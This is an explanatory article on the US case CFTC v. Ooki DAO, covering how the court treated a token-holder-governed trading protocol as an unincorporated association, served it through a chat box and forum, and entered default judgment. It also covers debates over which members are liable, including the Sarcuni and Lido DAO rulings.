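# CFTC v. Ooki DAO and liability for software-run organisations and AI agents

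## The bZx protocol, its transfer to Ooki DAO and the CFTC's lawsuit

*CFTC v. Ooki DAO* is a US court case about liability for a cryptocurrency trading platform that ran as software. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and other derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. Ooki DAO was a group of people who governed the platform by voting online. Nobody appeared in court for the group, and in June 2023 a federal court in California entered a default judgment against it, holding it liable as an unincorporated association (people who join by consent for a common purpose without forming a company).

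The case raises the question of who is liable when software performs an unlawful act. On the Ooki platform, code borrowed the money, made the trades and closed out losing positions without a broker. The same question arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as trading or signing transactions, without a human approving each one. The Ooki software was not an AI agent. It followed fixed steps whenever a user opened a position, and people with a known set of credentials could change those steps.

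### What the protocol did

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, LLC, a Delaware company, and were its only members. From about June 2019 the company ran the bZx protocol, a collection of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that a network of computers maintains, and a smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. Smart contracts need not be contracts in the legal sense, as William Orrick, the federal judge in Northern California who decided the case, pointed out in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022).

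The protocol let anyone with an Ethereum wallet use borrowed funds to bet on the price of one cryptocurrency against another. The steps below come from the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022), but the figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that one ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency, costs 1,000 DAI, a token whose price tracks the US dollar. A trader who expects ether to rise posts 1 ETH as collateral. The smart contract borrows 4,000 DAI from a pool that other users have funded, swaps it for 4 ETH on a separate exchange and locks up the new coins. It then sends the trader a token that represents the position. The trader has put in 1,000 DAI of value but gains or loses on 5 ETH, which is five-times leverage. Leaving out fees and interest, these are the results if the price then moves:

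| New price of 1 ETH | Value of 5 ETH | Loan to repay | Left for the trader | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 DAI | 5,500 DAI | 4,000 DAI | 1,500 DAI | +500 DAI (+50%) |
| 900 DAI | 4,500 DAI | 4,000 DAI | 500 DAI | −500 DAI (−50%) |
| 800 DAI | 4,000 DAI | 4,000 DAI | 0 DAI | −1,000 DAI (−100%) |

The last row should rarely occur. The protocol required collateral worth more than the loan (the example counts the purchased ether as collateral), and the code was designed to liquidate a position automatically when it lost too much value, selling the collateral to cover the loss. Positions rolled over every 28 days, so a trader could keep one open indefinitely.

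The users who funded the pool received tokens that earned interest, as well as BZRX governance tokens. Each BZRX token carried a vote on how the protocol should run. Bean and Kistner also held BZRX tokens. bZeroX took fees on loans and trades and a cut of the interest. By its own figures, it collected about $50,000 before June 2020 and about $500,000 between then and August 2021. It told customers on its website that there was "no need for any verification, KYC or AML" (KYC means "know your customer" identity checks, and AML means anti-money-laundering controls).

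Although the trades ran automatically, bZeroX could intervene at any time. It held administrator keys, which let it change the protocol's code, pause trading, block withdrawals or move funds held in the smart contracts. In February 2020, after one or more anonymous users drained money from the protocol through manipulative trades, bZeroX used the keys to pause trading and withdrawals and patch the code. It could not identify those users because it had never asked its customers who they were. The episode is good evidence that bZeroX controlled the protocol, which it had marketed as decentralised.

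### The transfer of August 2021

On about 23 August 2021, bZeroX handed the protocol to a new body, the bZx DAO. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that makes decisions by voting through smart contracts, often without registering as a company. Despite the word "autonomous", this DAO consisted of people who held BZRX tokens, and according to the CFTC it could act on the protocol only when they voted.

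The handover gave the DAO the administrator keys, and with them the power to rewrite the code or freeze the funds. The CFTC found in its settlement with Bean and Kistner, *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, that only the two men had held the keys until then.

The protocol otherwise worked as before, offering the same leveraged positions and charging the same kinds of fees. The fees went into a treasury on the blockchain, and token holders controlled withdrawals by vote. The DAO now controlled the website, which still advertised the absence of identity checks and still accepted customers from the United States. The founders stayed on. Bean worked on protocol development and marketing for the DAO, and Kistner worked on marketing, business planning and budgets. Both made proposals and voted their tokens.

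Kistner had told bZx users on a public call that the transfer would make bZx "future-proof", so that when regulators asked the company to comply there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". The CFTC found that both Kistner and Bean expected the transfer to put the protocol beyond the reach of US regulators, although it quoted no similar remark from Bean.

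The CFTC described this episode in stronger terms than Kistner did in the quoted passage. In its press release, the CFTC (2022) wrote that the founders had touted the new arrangement as "enforcement-proof". The agency's enforcement director, McGinley (2023), said in *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* that the founders had "the explicit goal of operating an illegal trading platform without legal accountability". Kistner's words are damaging because they show that he expected regulators to make demands and wanted nobody to be in a position to meet them, but he did not say that the platform was illegal.

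### How a proposal became a decision

Any token holder could propose a change to the protocol or to the DAO's business. Discussion began on an online forum, and proposals without much support usually ended there. If a proposal had more support, the DAO could hold a non-binding "snapshot" vote to gauge it. A binding vote could follow on the blockchain, using a voting program adapted from another protocol, Compound. The software counted the votes, but people authorised by the DAO carried out the result.

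On about 24 August 2021, a day after the transfer, the founders used this procedure to propose a general budget for marketing, operations, development, community management and legal expenses. The snapshot vote was unanimous, the binding vote passed in September, and the treasury paid out. In December the token holders voted to rename the group Ooki DAO, which members described as a "rebrand". The protocol took the new name as well, and holders could convert their BZRX tokens into Ooki tokens with the same function.

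In another vote that December, the DAO agreed to use its treasury to compensate members and other users who had lost money in a theft. In November 2021 an attacker had tricked one of the DAO's developers with a targeted phishing message and, through that developer, stolen assets from the protocol. In voting for compensation, token holders spent common funds on a common problem, much as a company's board might. The theft fits the CFTC's account less well, because if an attacker could reach protocol assets through one developer, at least some practical access lay with an individual, even though the DAO was supposed to act only by vote.

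### The two actions of 22 September 2022

On the same day, the CFTC issued an administrative order that both opened and settled a case against bZeroX, Bean and Kistner, and filed a lawsuit in the Northern District of California with Ooki DAO as the only defendant. Commissioner Mersinger refused to support the agency's approach (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, 2022).

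The settlement made bZeroX and its founders jointly and severally liable for $250,000, so the CFTC could collect the whole sum from any one of them. They had to stop violating the rules and cooperate with the agency, including in any suit against Ooki DAO. They also had to stop participating in the DAO, which meant they could not make proposals, directly or indirectly, or vote any tokens they still owned. The order covered the company's conduct up to the transfer. For the founders, it also covered the period after the transfer, on the theory that they were liable as members of the DAO.

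Bean and Kistner settled without admitting or denying the CFTC's findings. Judge Orrick later wrote in the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) that they had "admitted to the unlawful operation of the trading platform". That overstates the settlement, although they did agree that the findings would count as true in other proceedings involving the CFTC, provided that, with narrow exceptions, the settlement order was not the sole basis for the proceeding. This concession made the founders' position much weaker in any later dispute with the agency. The settlement order expressly left the charges against Ooki DAO open.

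The lawsuit covered the period from 23 August 2021 onwards. The CFTC made three charges under the Commodity Exchange Act (CEA), the statute it enforces, and related regulations.

1. Unlawful off-exchange trading. The CEA treats certain leveraged commodity deals with ordinary customers as if they were futures, unless the buyer actually receives the commodity within 28 days. Such deals must take place on an exchange that the CFTC has approved. "Ordinary" is a broad category here, since an individual generally needs more than $10 million in discretionary investments to fall outside it. The CFTC counted cryptocurrencies as commodities, and the bZx protocol was not an approved exchange.

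2. Acting as an unregistered futures commission merchant. This is the legal name for a business that solicits or accepts orders for such trades and takes money or property to secure them. A registered merchant must, among other things, keep customers' assets separate so that they are safe if the firm fails.

3. Having no customer identification or anti-money-laundering programme. Futures commission merchants must verify who their customers are, keep records and check names against lists of suspected terrorists. This charge depends on the second, because the duty applies only to a business that is acting as a futures commission merchant.

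These rules govern the running of a trading business and do not prohibit writing code as such. The CFTC alleged that Ooki DAO had run such a business "by and through its members", as well as through any officers, employees or agents, but it did not name any token holder as a defendant. It asked the court for an injunction, civil penalties, trading bans, restitution for customers and the surrender of profits.

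### From filing to judgment

Ooki DAO had no office and no officer who could accept legal papers, so the CFTC sent the complaint through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted notice in its online forum. The group noticed. A forum post of 27 September 2022 invited members to discuss a response, and the DAO's official Twitter account publicised the discussion the next day. On 10 October the DAO held a snapshot vote on how to respond, according to the CFTC's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Opposition to Motions for Reconsideration* (2022). Its members thus put the lawsuit through the first stages of the procedure they used for budgets and names, but the DAO never filed an answer. The main dates in court were these:

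- 27 September 2022: The CFTC asked the court to accept service through the chat box and forum.
- 3 October 2022: Judge Orrick granted the request. That month four outside groups sought to challenge it as amici, meaning outsiders whom a court allows to file arguments. They were LeXpunK, the DeFi Education Fund and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz.
- 7 December 2022: At a hearing, the CFTC said that Bean and Kistner still held tokens. Judge Orrick ordered the agency to serve them as well, and it did.
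- 20 December 2022: Judge Orrick rejected the amici's arguments and ruled that service was complete.
- 10 January 2023: The deadline for an answer passed. The CFTC went back to court the next day to seek a default, as reported in CoinDesk's *CFTC Calls for Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO in Ongoing Lawsuit* (2023).
- 7 April 2023: The CFTC filed its formal motion for default judgment, the date given in FX News Group's *CFTC pushes for $643k fine to be imposed on Ooki DAO*.
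- 8 June 2023: Judge Orrick granted the motion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) set a penalty of $643,542, permanently banned Ooki DAO from trading and registration, and required the removal of its trading website.

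## How the court made Ooki DAO a defendant and held it liable

Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case in two orders. On 20 December 2022, he held that the CFTC could sue Ooki DAO in its own name and had properly notified it of the suit. On 8 June 2023, he held that the DAO had violated the Commodity Exchange Act. Most of the reasoning is in the December order, where he answered the objections of the four amici, and he relied heavily on that order in June.

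### People or software

Three of the amici argued that Ooki DAO was a technology and that there was no organisation to sue. In its opening brief, the DeFi Education Fund (2022) compared the DAO to the open-source software behind Bitcoin and Ethereum. It pointed out that, by the CFTC's own account, the protocol opened leveraged positions without any token holder taking part. Judge Orrick summarised the objection as a claim that suing the DAO was like trying to hold "the internet" liable.

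He rejected it because of who controlled the protocol. bZeroX had used its administrator keys to run and change the software, so the CFTC could have sued the company for what it did with them. Token holders then took over the keys, and the CFTC could sue them as a group for the same reason. The CFTC had made a similar distinction in its brief, describing the Ooki Protocol as the software and the Ooki DAO as the organisation of voters who controlled it.

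Judge Orrick said that the technology argument failed "at least in this specific case". His answer depends on bZeroX having handed over the keys. He did not have to decide a case in which the company had destroyed them and left behind code that nobody could change, so that no second group took the company's place.

### The test for an unincorporated association

A group can be sued under its own name only if the law gives it that capacity. In federal court, this depends first on the law of the state where the court sits. California allows suits against an unincorporated association, which it defines as two or more persons who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Its courts also ask whether the group uses a common name and whether fairness requires treating it as a legal entity. In the December order, Judge Orrick found that the CFTC had alleged enough to satisfy each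 of these elements.

The requirement of two or more persons was easy to meet once the judge had decided that the DAO consisted of its token holders. No amicus denied that token holders were persons.

Mutual consent was more disputed. The DeFi Education Fund argued that token holders accepted no duties to one another. Its reply brief (DeFi Education Fund, 2022) compared them to people who vote in a Twitter poll, who do not form an association with the other voters by doing so. Judge Orrick thought that the amici had misunderstood the element, which concerns whether people consented to join the group. A member who loses or skips a vote has still joined. Anyone who did not want a say in governing the protocol could have sold the tokens or given them away.

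Judge Orrick did not discuss the Twitter comparison, but the facts he relied on suggest an answer, since people who vote in a poll do not gain control of a shared treasury. The Fund argued more persuasively that the founders, or others with technical access, had to carry out what the token holders wanted, which would make the votes look more like advice. But the judge was working from the complaint, which alleged that the token holders were in control.

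Judge Orrick described the group's common purpose as governing the DAO, particularly through the use of its treasury. The Fund objected that a person who votes only to change the DAO's name has not adopted the aim of soliciting illegal trades. This makes no difference under the judge's broader definition, because voting on the name is also governing. He even suggested that people who never voted belonged to the group, since the amici had offered no other reason for holding a token. This is one of the weaker steps in the order, because the tokens were freely tradable and some buyers presumably hoped to resell them at a profit.

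The purpose also had to be lawful. Andreessen Horowitz relied on California decisions holding that street gangs were not unincorporated associations because their members had not come together for a lawful purpose. The firm asked the court, in a brief quoted in Baker McKenzie's *How to Serve Process on a DAO* (2022), to make the CFTC rewrite its allegations to separate the DAO's lawful purposes from its unlawful ones.

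Judge Orrick saw no need, because running a trading platform for retail customers is legal if the operator follows the rules, and the CFTC had not alleged that the DAO's purpose was to break them. He added that the court in the leading case had described the gang before it as having "no social benefits", whereas the amici had praised blockchain software as a way to solve social problems.

This answer separates what the group did (run a trading platform) from why the founders chose a DAO (to escape regulators). The distinction is reasonable, but McGinley later blurred it by saying that the founders' goal was to run an illegal platform. Taken literally, that remark would have helped Andreessen Horowitz's argument under California law.

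Nobody disputed that the group used a common name, so the remaining question was whether it was fair to treat the group as an entity that could be sued. Judge Orrick wrote that the protocol was, according to the complaint, operating unregistered in violation of federal law, "and someone must be responsible". He found it fair to choose the entity that governed the protocol. His point about responsibility is weaker because the settlement had already made bZeroX and its founders liable for a penalty. The CFTC had a more practical reason to sue the DAO as well, since no individual member controlled the platform or the treasury, and a suit against the group offered a better chance of stopping the trading and reaching the money.

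In a footnote, Judge Orrick added that Ooki DAO also met the federal definition of an unincorporated association, which is a voluntary group of persons, without a charter, who join by mutual consent to promote a common objective. The objective does not have to be lawful, so the gang cases do not prevent Ooki DAO from qualifying under federal law. Courts have applied this definition to a darts association and to an Arizona chapter of the Satanic Temple, whose members had joined at different times and held different beliefs.

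The DeFi Education Fund replied that the members of such groups actively work together. It cited a 2019 case in which the same district court let the app maker Niantic sue a group of hackers as an association, because they had collaborated on unauthorised versions of its apps. Judge Orrick also cited the case as a guide to defining a group's purpose. Going by the CFTC's account of the budget and compensation votes, Ooki's token holders seem more like the hackers than like strangers answering a poll. The comparison fits those who made proposals better than those who only held tokens.

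### Serving papers on a group with no address

Before a court can exercise power over a defendant, the plaintiff must formally deliver the summons and complaint, a step called service of process. The CFTC had searched law enforcement databases and the business registers of all 50 states without finding anyone authorised to accept papers for Ooki DAO. The federal rules allowed it to follow California law instead, which offered three routes:

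1. Deliver the papers to an officer or a designated agent. The DAO had neither.
2. With a judge's permission, deliver them to one or more members and mail a copy to the group's last known address. The DAO had no address.
3. If no other provision fits, use any method that is "reasonably calculated to give actual notice".

The CFTC took the third route, using a chat-box message and a forum post. Orrick (2022) approved this method in the one-page *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service* and treated service as complete from 22 September, the day the CFTC sent the papers.

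The chat box was a pop-up window that invited visitors to "Ask us anything, or share your feedback". According to the DeFi Education Fund, it did not show who would receive their messages. The forum was open to users and developers as well as token holders. The Fund argued that the CFTC had not shown that any of the people whose votes were at issue had seen either the chat box or the forum.

Judge Orrick relied on *Rio Properties*, a 2002 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The defendant in that case was a foreign business that had set itself up so that the public could reach it only by email, and the court allowed the plaintiff to serve it that way. Ooki DAO had similarly left the public no way to contact it except through its website and perhaps social media. *Rio Properties* applied a different rule, one for defendants abroad, but Judge Orrick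 found its reasoning persuasive. He also considered the forum better than a newspaper notice, which courts accept as a last resort even though it rarely reaches the defendant.

The forum was a sensible place to post because the DAO's snapshot votes grew out of discussions there, so at least some token holders must have been reading it. There was also evidence that the DAO had received notice: the forum thread, the tweet, the snapshot vote on how to respond and, by the CFTC's count, at least 49 messages about the complaint in the DAO's Telegram channel by 14 November 2022. Judge Orrick accepted that no single item proved notice but found that together they were more than enough. The CFTC did not have to notify every token holder, as the amici conceded.

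The judge did not answer the DeFi Education Fund's objection that the CFTC never showed where its chat message was received. The location mattered because the rule he applied covers service within the United States.

A separate problem was that the CFTC had not served the two token holders it knew of. In an order issued five days after the December hearing, Judge Orrick wrote that it "seems clear" that the DAO had actual notice, but that the CFTC should serve at least one identifiable token holder or explain why this was impossible (quoted in Zaslowsky 2022, *Service of Process on DAO*). The lawyer for Bean and Kistner accepted the papers for them only as individuals.

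In the December order, Judge Orrick called this extra step "a belt-and-suspenders procedure" and held that service through the chat box and forum met the legal requirements. He also moved the official date of service to 20 December. A plaintiff should still be cautious about relying on the chat box alone, because the founders had received the papers by the time he ruled.

### How the default led to liability

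In December, Judge Orrick had stressed that the DAO's capacity to be sued did not settle whether it was liable under the CEA. He left that question for a later stage, when the DAO could contest it. The DAO never appeared, and the CFTC asked for a default judgment.

Before granting a default judgment, a judge takes the properly pleaded facts about liability as true but must still decide whether they amount to a violation. The court must also have jurisdiction, and Judge Orrick asked the CFTC for more material on this point. The agency filed declarations that Kistner had acted for the DAO while in the United States and that Bean had advertised the protocol on Twitter from there. The judge also weighs several factors, including the sum at stake, the likelihood of a dispute about the facts and the general preference for deciding cases on their merits.

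The main legal question was whether Ooki DAO was a "person", since the CEA imposes liability on "any person". The statute includes associations in that term but does not define "association". The DeFi Education Fund had argued in 2022 that the legal authorities the CFTC cited dealt with a group's ability to take part in a lawsuit, not with the meaning of the CEA.

In the June order, Judge Orrick replied that the California and federal definitions were not limited to service. He held that Ooki DAO met both, for the reasons he had given in December, and was therefore an association under the CEA. He used a finding made for a preliminary purpose to decide the question he had set aside. His reading of "association" is natural, but he reached it quickly. LeXpunK had urged him to choose the definition that best suited the CEA's regulatory scheme, and he responded in a footnote that LeXpunK seemed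 to prefer the federal definition anyway.

He then found that the pleaded facts supported each of the three charges:

- **Off-exchange trading.** Ooki DAO "executed" the leveraged transactions by controlling the protocol and providing the platform and the pool of funds. It did not matter that no token holder approved the individual trades.
- **Acting as an unregistered futures commission merchant.** The DAO solicited trades through its website, social media and the founders' statements. Judge Orrick did not separately discuss whether it took money or property to secure the trades, which is also part of the definition.
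- **No customer identification programme.** Once Ooki DAO counted as a futures commission merchant, the lack of customer checks was enough.

The amici filed another brief opposing the judgment. Judge Orrick found only one factual dispute in it, about whether the DAO could operate or control the protocol. The amici said token holders' votes did not involve activities such as letting users open orders or enter positions. Judge Orrick answered that he had "determined otherwise" in December. But in December he had taken his account of the keys from the complaint to decide a motion about service. The court therefore never heard evidence on control of the protocol, the fact that made Ooki DAO an entity.

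### The penalty, the injunction and the website

The CFTC's regulations allowed a penalty of $214,514 for each violation. The agency counted one violation for each of the three provisions that the DAO had broken, regardless of the number of trades or customers:

3 × $214,514 = $643,542

Judge Orrick considered the penalty against Ooki DAO proportionate and noted that another court had imposed $31.8 million in an earlier CFTC case. He awarded no restitution to customers, although the complaint had asked for it.

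Judge Orrick granted a permanent injunction because the violations were continuing and because bZeroX had apparently transferred the protocol to avoid regulation. The amici opposed removing the website. A default judgment cannot exceed what the complaint demands, because a defendant needs to know the stakes when deciding whether to respond. Orrick held that the complaint had given enough warning, since it described the website as a means of committing the violations and asked for an injunction against them. He wrote that removal might be the only way to make the injunction effective.

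The court also ordered any US web host or domain registrar that learned of the judgment to take down the trading pages under its control, preserve records and tell the CFTC about other sites run by the DAO. This order did not depend on the DAO's obedience, and it is much easier to enforce because hosts and registrars are ordinary companies with addresses. The judgment contains no similar instruction for the smart contracts, which run on the Ethereum network rather than on a web host's servers.

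### The ruling's weight as precedent

The day after the judgment, McGinley called the holding that Ooki DAO is a "person" a "precedent-setting decision". Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* reported that legal experts said the default judgment had limited power to set precedent. The experts' view is more accurate, because a federal district judge's rulings do not bind other judges, even in the same district, though other judges may find them persuasive.

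How persuasive the rulings are depends on the issue. The December ruling on capacity and service followed full argument between the CFTC and four well-represented amici, but it expressly left liability under the CEA open. The June ruling decided liability, and Judge Orrick again considered a brief from the amici, but he took the facts from the CFTC's complaint. He declined to adopt the "Findings of Fact" section of the agency's proposed order as findings. A judge in a later case could therefore agree with all his legal conclusions and still rule for a DAO that appeared in court and proved that its token holders did not control the software.

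The amici had predicted a default and suspected that the CFTC wanted one. Seira (2022), in *Paradigm Files Amicus Brief in CFTC Action Against "Ooki DAO"*, wrote that the action "seems designed to go unopposed". Paradigm argued in its brief, quoted in CoinDesk's *Crypto Venture Capital Fund Paradigm Also Wants CFTC to Serve Ooki DAO's Members* (2022), that all token holders had a strong reason to stay away, because the CFTC had not located any of them individually but was threatening to hold them jointly and severally liable. LeXpunK and the DeFi Education Fund also thought that the CFTC was aiming for a default, according to Shearman & Sterling's *CFTC Delivers Notice to Ooki via Chat Box*. The Fund's reply brief described a "Catch-22" in which the CFTC wanted to postpone the question of whether the DAO was an association, but after a default there would probably be no chance to argue it.

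Judge Orrick was unconvinced. He wrote in December that the DAO knew about the lawsuit and that if it failed to appear, that would be "because of its strategic decision". He quoted this passage in June when he granted the judgment. It is a good answer to the objection about notice but not to the one about incentives, because a token holder who had read the whole complaint would have had just as much reason to keep quiet.

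The amici's warning proved only partly right. Judge Orrick considered their arguments about whether the DAO was an unincorporated association before he ruled on liability, and the DeFi Education Fund had offered to help defend any affected token holder. But because the amici were not parties, they could not present a defence for the DAO or appeal against the result.

The CFTC also pointed out that to collect from any member, it would have to bring a further claim, in which that person could deny being a member or raise other defences. The DeFi Education Fund replied that by then the court would already have decided that the DAO was an association and had broken the law.

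## Which people answer for a DAO's violations

The June 2023 judgment does not order any token holder to pay. To win a further claim against an individual, the CFTC would have to show that the person belonged to the association and that the law makes members pay for its violations, and Judge Orrick did not decide either question.

The judge came closest to addressing members' personal liability in his December 2022 order, where he doubted that the CFTC could make individual token holders hand over money from the DAO's treasury. He did not say whether the CFTC could pursue a member's own savings, which was what the amici feared.

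### Who belongs to the group

According to the CFTC's settlement order with Bean and Kistner, a holder who votes tokens to affect a governance decision has joined the group that governs the protocol. The order called voting "an unambiguous way" to join, which leaves open the possibility of other ways. The complaint against the DAO was narrower, describing the association as the holders who vote.

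Judge Orrick went further in the December order by including people who never vote. He wrote that holding a token for part of the period covered by the lawsuit was enough. In a footnote, he applied this to Bean and Kistner, who still had tokens although the settlement barred them from voting. He attributed the idea to the CFTC, but the agency's complaint had not included people who never vote.

If voting creates membership, token holders can avoid it by abstaining, but if holding tokens is enough, they would have to sell them or give them away. Judge Orrick was deciding whether the CFTC had notified the DAO, so a broad definition of membership did little harm. A court deciding whether to make a particular holder pay would have good reason to reconsider who counts as a member.

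### The CFTC's case against the founders as members

The CFTC applied its theory to named people only in the settlement. For the period before the transfer, it held Bean and Kistner liable because they controlled bZeroX. For the period afterwards, the CFTC relied on their membership of the DAO, in four steps:

1. Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association run for profit. It charged fees, earned revenue, had distributed some of that revenue to members and had never sought nonprofit status.
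2. Under partnership law, members of a for-profit association are personally liable for its debts.
3. Bean and Kistner had voted their tokens, so they were members.
4. They were therefore personally liable for the DAO's violations.

The first step is important because different rules govern nonprofit associations. Under agency law, a member's liability in those associations generally depends on whether the member authorised the act or took part in it.

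The fourth step is the most open to challenge, since it treats the violation of a federal statute like an unpaid debt. The CFTC supported it with two contract cases and one personal injury case. It also quoted the court's remark in one of the contract cases that people often join such associations out of "sheer ignorance" of how much they could owe. The court was describing a known hazard of the rule, and a person who buys a token online and votes once seems especially likely to face it.

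No court tested this reasoning, because the founders settled. They were also unusual members because they had created the protocol and kept promoting it after the transfer, so the CFTC had evidence about their conduct that it would not have about most voters.

### Commissioner Mersinger's dissent

Mersinger accepted that the CEA applies to associations and that a decentralised organisation has to obey it. She would also have voted for a settlement that held the founders liable only as the people who controlled bZeroX. But she objected to making people liable for a DAO's violations because they had voted.

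No provision of the CEA does this, Mersinger argued. The statute gives the CFTC three ways to hold one person responsible for a violation by another:

- **Principal and agent.** If an official, agent or other person acts for someone else within the scope of their employment or office, the law treats the act as belonging to both. The "someone else" can be an individual or an association.
- **Aiding and abetting.** The CFTC must show that a violation occurred, that the helper knew about the underlying wrongdoing and that the helper intentionally assisted. The helper does not need to know that the conduct is illegal.
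- **Control person.** A person who directly or indirectly controls a violator can be liable for the violation. The CFTC must prove that this person either failed to act in good faith or knowingly induced the violation.

Someone whose only involvement was a vote on renaming the DAO would probably fall outside all three, because a single small vote does not control the group and a new name does not help anyone place an illegal trade.

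Mersinger thought the CFTC had avoided these requirements by borrowing from state law on private disputes. In the personal injury case it cited, a plaintiff who slipped and broke a leg won $7,500. She doubted that such cases could justify civil penalties, an order to stop violating the law and a ban on taking part in the DAO, sanctions that only a government can impose.

She illustrated the unfairness with two token holders, A and B. While they hold tokens, the DAO takes a single vote, on a subject unrelated to the CEA. Only A votes. Under the CFTC's definition, A becomes personally liable for any violation by the DAO, perhaps without knowing it, and B does not.

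The same rule discourages people from voting, including those who want the DAO to comply with the law. A token holder who voted for Ooki DAO to start checking its customers' identities would have become a member, and would have faced a member's liability if the proposal failed. Judge Orrick's broader definition would treat A and B alike, but only by exposing B to liability too. Mersinger probably would not have welcomed that solution, since she opposed taking legal action against everyone with any affiliation to the DAO.

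She also objected to the way the CFTC had announced its position. Neither the agency nor its staff had ever told the public that a governance vote could make someone personally liable. She wanted the CFTC to propose rules on who is a member of a DAO and who is liable for its violations, and to invite comments. Short of that, it could have issued guidance or held a public roundtable.

She considered all of this unnecessary for the founders, because they would have been liable for aiding and abetting anyway. They had set up the DAO to run a protocol like the one they had run unlawfully through bZeroX, and they continued to solicit customers for it. Their belief that the DAO was beyond the CFTC's reach was no defence, since they knew what it was doing and intended to help.

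This alternative is convincing for Bean and Kistner, but it would be much harder to use against other token holders. The CFTC would need evidence of what each of them knew and intended, and most were anonymous. Mersinger anticipated this difficulty and wrote that it would be even worse for the agency to bypass the statute's three routes to liability because liability under them was hard to prove.

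### Private suits against DAO members

Private plaintiffs have tried to hold individuals liable, which the CFTC's lawsuit did not do. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, people who lost money in the November 2021 theft sued the DAO, its founders and others for negligence. The attacker had taken about $55 million, including $1.7 million from these plaintiffs. The CFTC sued the same DAO under its later name, Ooki DAO.

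In March 2023, about ten weeks before the Ooki judgment, a federal court in the Southern District of California ruled that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the DAO was a general partnership. This legal form arises by default when people run a business together for profit, and each partner is personally liable for its debts. The lawyers Matsumura and Hopkins explain in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* that every token holder was plausibly a partner on the alleged facts, because holders were said to have a right to share in the profits. The court let claims proceed against alleged members because they could be jointly and severally liable for the DAO's negligence.

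The next major ruling came in November 2024, in a case about Lido DAO, which runs a staking service on the Ethereum blockchain. People who help to confirm transactions on Ethereum must deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, as a stake, and they earn rewards. Lido pools its customers' ether, stakes it and passes on 90% of the rewards. It keeps 5% and gives the other 5% to the operators who do the confirming. Holders of a token called LDO vote to choose these operators.

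Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO tokens in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss that June. He sued Lido DAO under the Securities Act, claiming that LDO was a security that the DAO should have registered. He also sued four investment firms as partners in the DAO. Two of them, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, had filed amicus briefs in the Ooki case.

Lido DAO did not appear in court at first. In June 2024 the court accepted service through public postings, and Lido's token holders had to decide whether to respond. A proposal on their forum, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, acknowledged that sending a lawyer might make Lido look like an organisation capable of defending a lawsuit, but pointed out that a court had reached the same conclusion about Ooki DAO even though it had stayed away. The holders voted to authorise up to 200,000 DAI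 for a company called Dolphin CL to seek dismissal.

Dolphin argued that Lido was autonomous software that ran without human management, and that its votes were only polls. In *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al*, Judge Chhabria (2024) rejected this argument. According to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees, which the judge called "the actions of an entity run by people". Even if anyone could copy the software, Samuels was suing the group that operated one particular version of it. The vote to hire Dolphin also fits poorly with Dolphin's argument, because software does not ordinarily hire a company to argue on its behalf.

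Judge Chhabria then asked whether that group could be a partnership. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. The investment firms objected that a new partner normally needs the consent of all the others, whereas anyone can buy LDO. The judge replied that partners can change this rule by agreement, even an implied one, and that Lido's founders had plausibly done so when they designed the tokens.

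He left open who the partners were. Samuels claimed that they were the holders with enough tokens to take a meaningful part in running the business. Judge Chhabria thought that the evidence might eventually point to a smaller group, such as the founders alone, or to a larger one that included every holder. For the time being, he tested each firm against Samuels's theory:

- Paradigm had bought 100 million LDO, a tenth of all the tokens, and had reportedly guided Lido's development. The claim against it could proceed.
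- Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance. The claim against it could proceed too.
- Dragonfly was "a closer call". It had spent $25 million, then voted its tokens in favour of selling itself more and said that it looked forward to being more active.
- Robot Ventures had bought tokens and praised the project, but Samuels did not allege that it had taken part in governance. Judge Chhabria dismissed the claim against it, though Samuels could ask to add the firm again if he found evidence of a more active role.

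Under Judge Orrick's description of Ooki DAO, Robot Ventures would have belonged to the group simply because it held tokens. The two judges were answering different questions, since one was deciding whether a group had received notice and the other whether a firm might have to pay. Together with *Sarcuni*, the rulings leave token holders with several possible definitions:

| Source | Who belongs | Does a holder who never votes belong? | What was at issue |
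|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC, settlement and complaint | Holders who vote | Not under the complaint's definition | The founders' liability and the suit against the DAO |
| Judge Orrick, December order | All holders | Yes | Notice to the DAO |
| *Sarcuni* | All holders | Yes | Whether the claims could proceed |
| Samuels's theory, accepted for now by Chhabria | Holders able to take a meaningful part in the business | Possibly, if the holding is large | Whether the claims could proceed |

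Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz also made an argument similar to Mersinger's. The section of the Securities Act that Samuels relied on makes a person who offers or sells an unregistered security liable. It does not mention partners, but a neighbouring section does, so the two firms inferred that Congress had not meant partners to be liable. Judge Chhabria disagreed. He reasoned that federal law makes the partnership liable, because the Act counts a partnership as a "person", and that California law then makes the partners share the partnership's obligations.

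The CFTC could use the same reasoning, since the CEA's definition of "person" also includes partnerships and associations. This reasoning would be strongest against Mersinger's objection if the CFTC were collecting money that a court had already ordered the DAO to pay. Banning a member from voting would be harder to justify this way, because a ban does not collect a debt. Judge Chhabria did not have to consider that difference, because Samuels was seeking compensation and had no power to impose sanctions.

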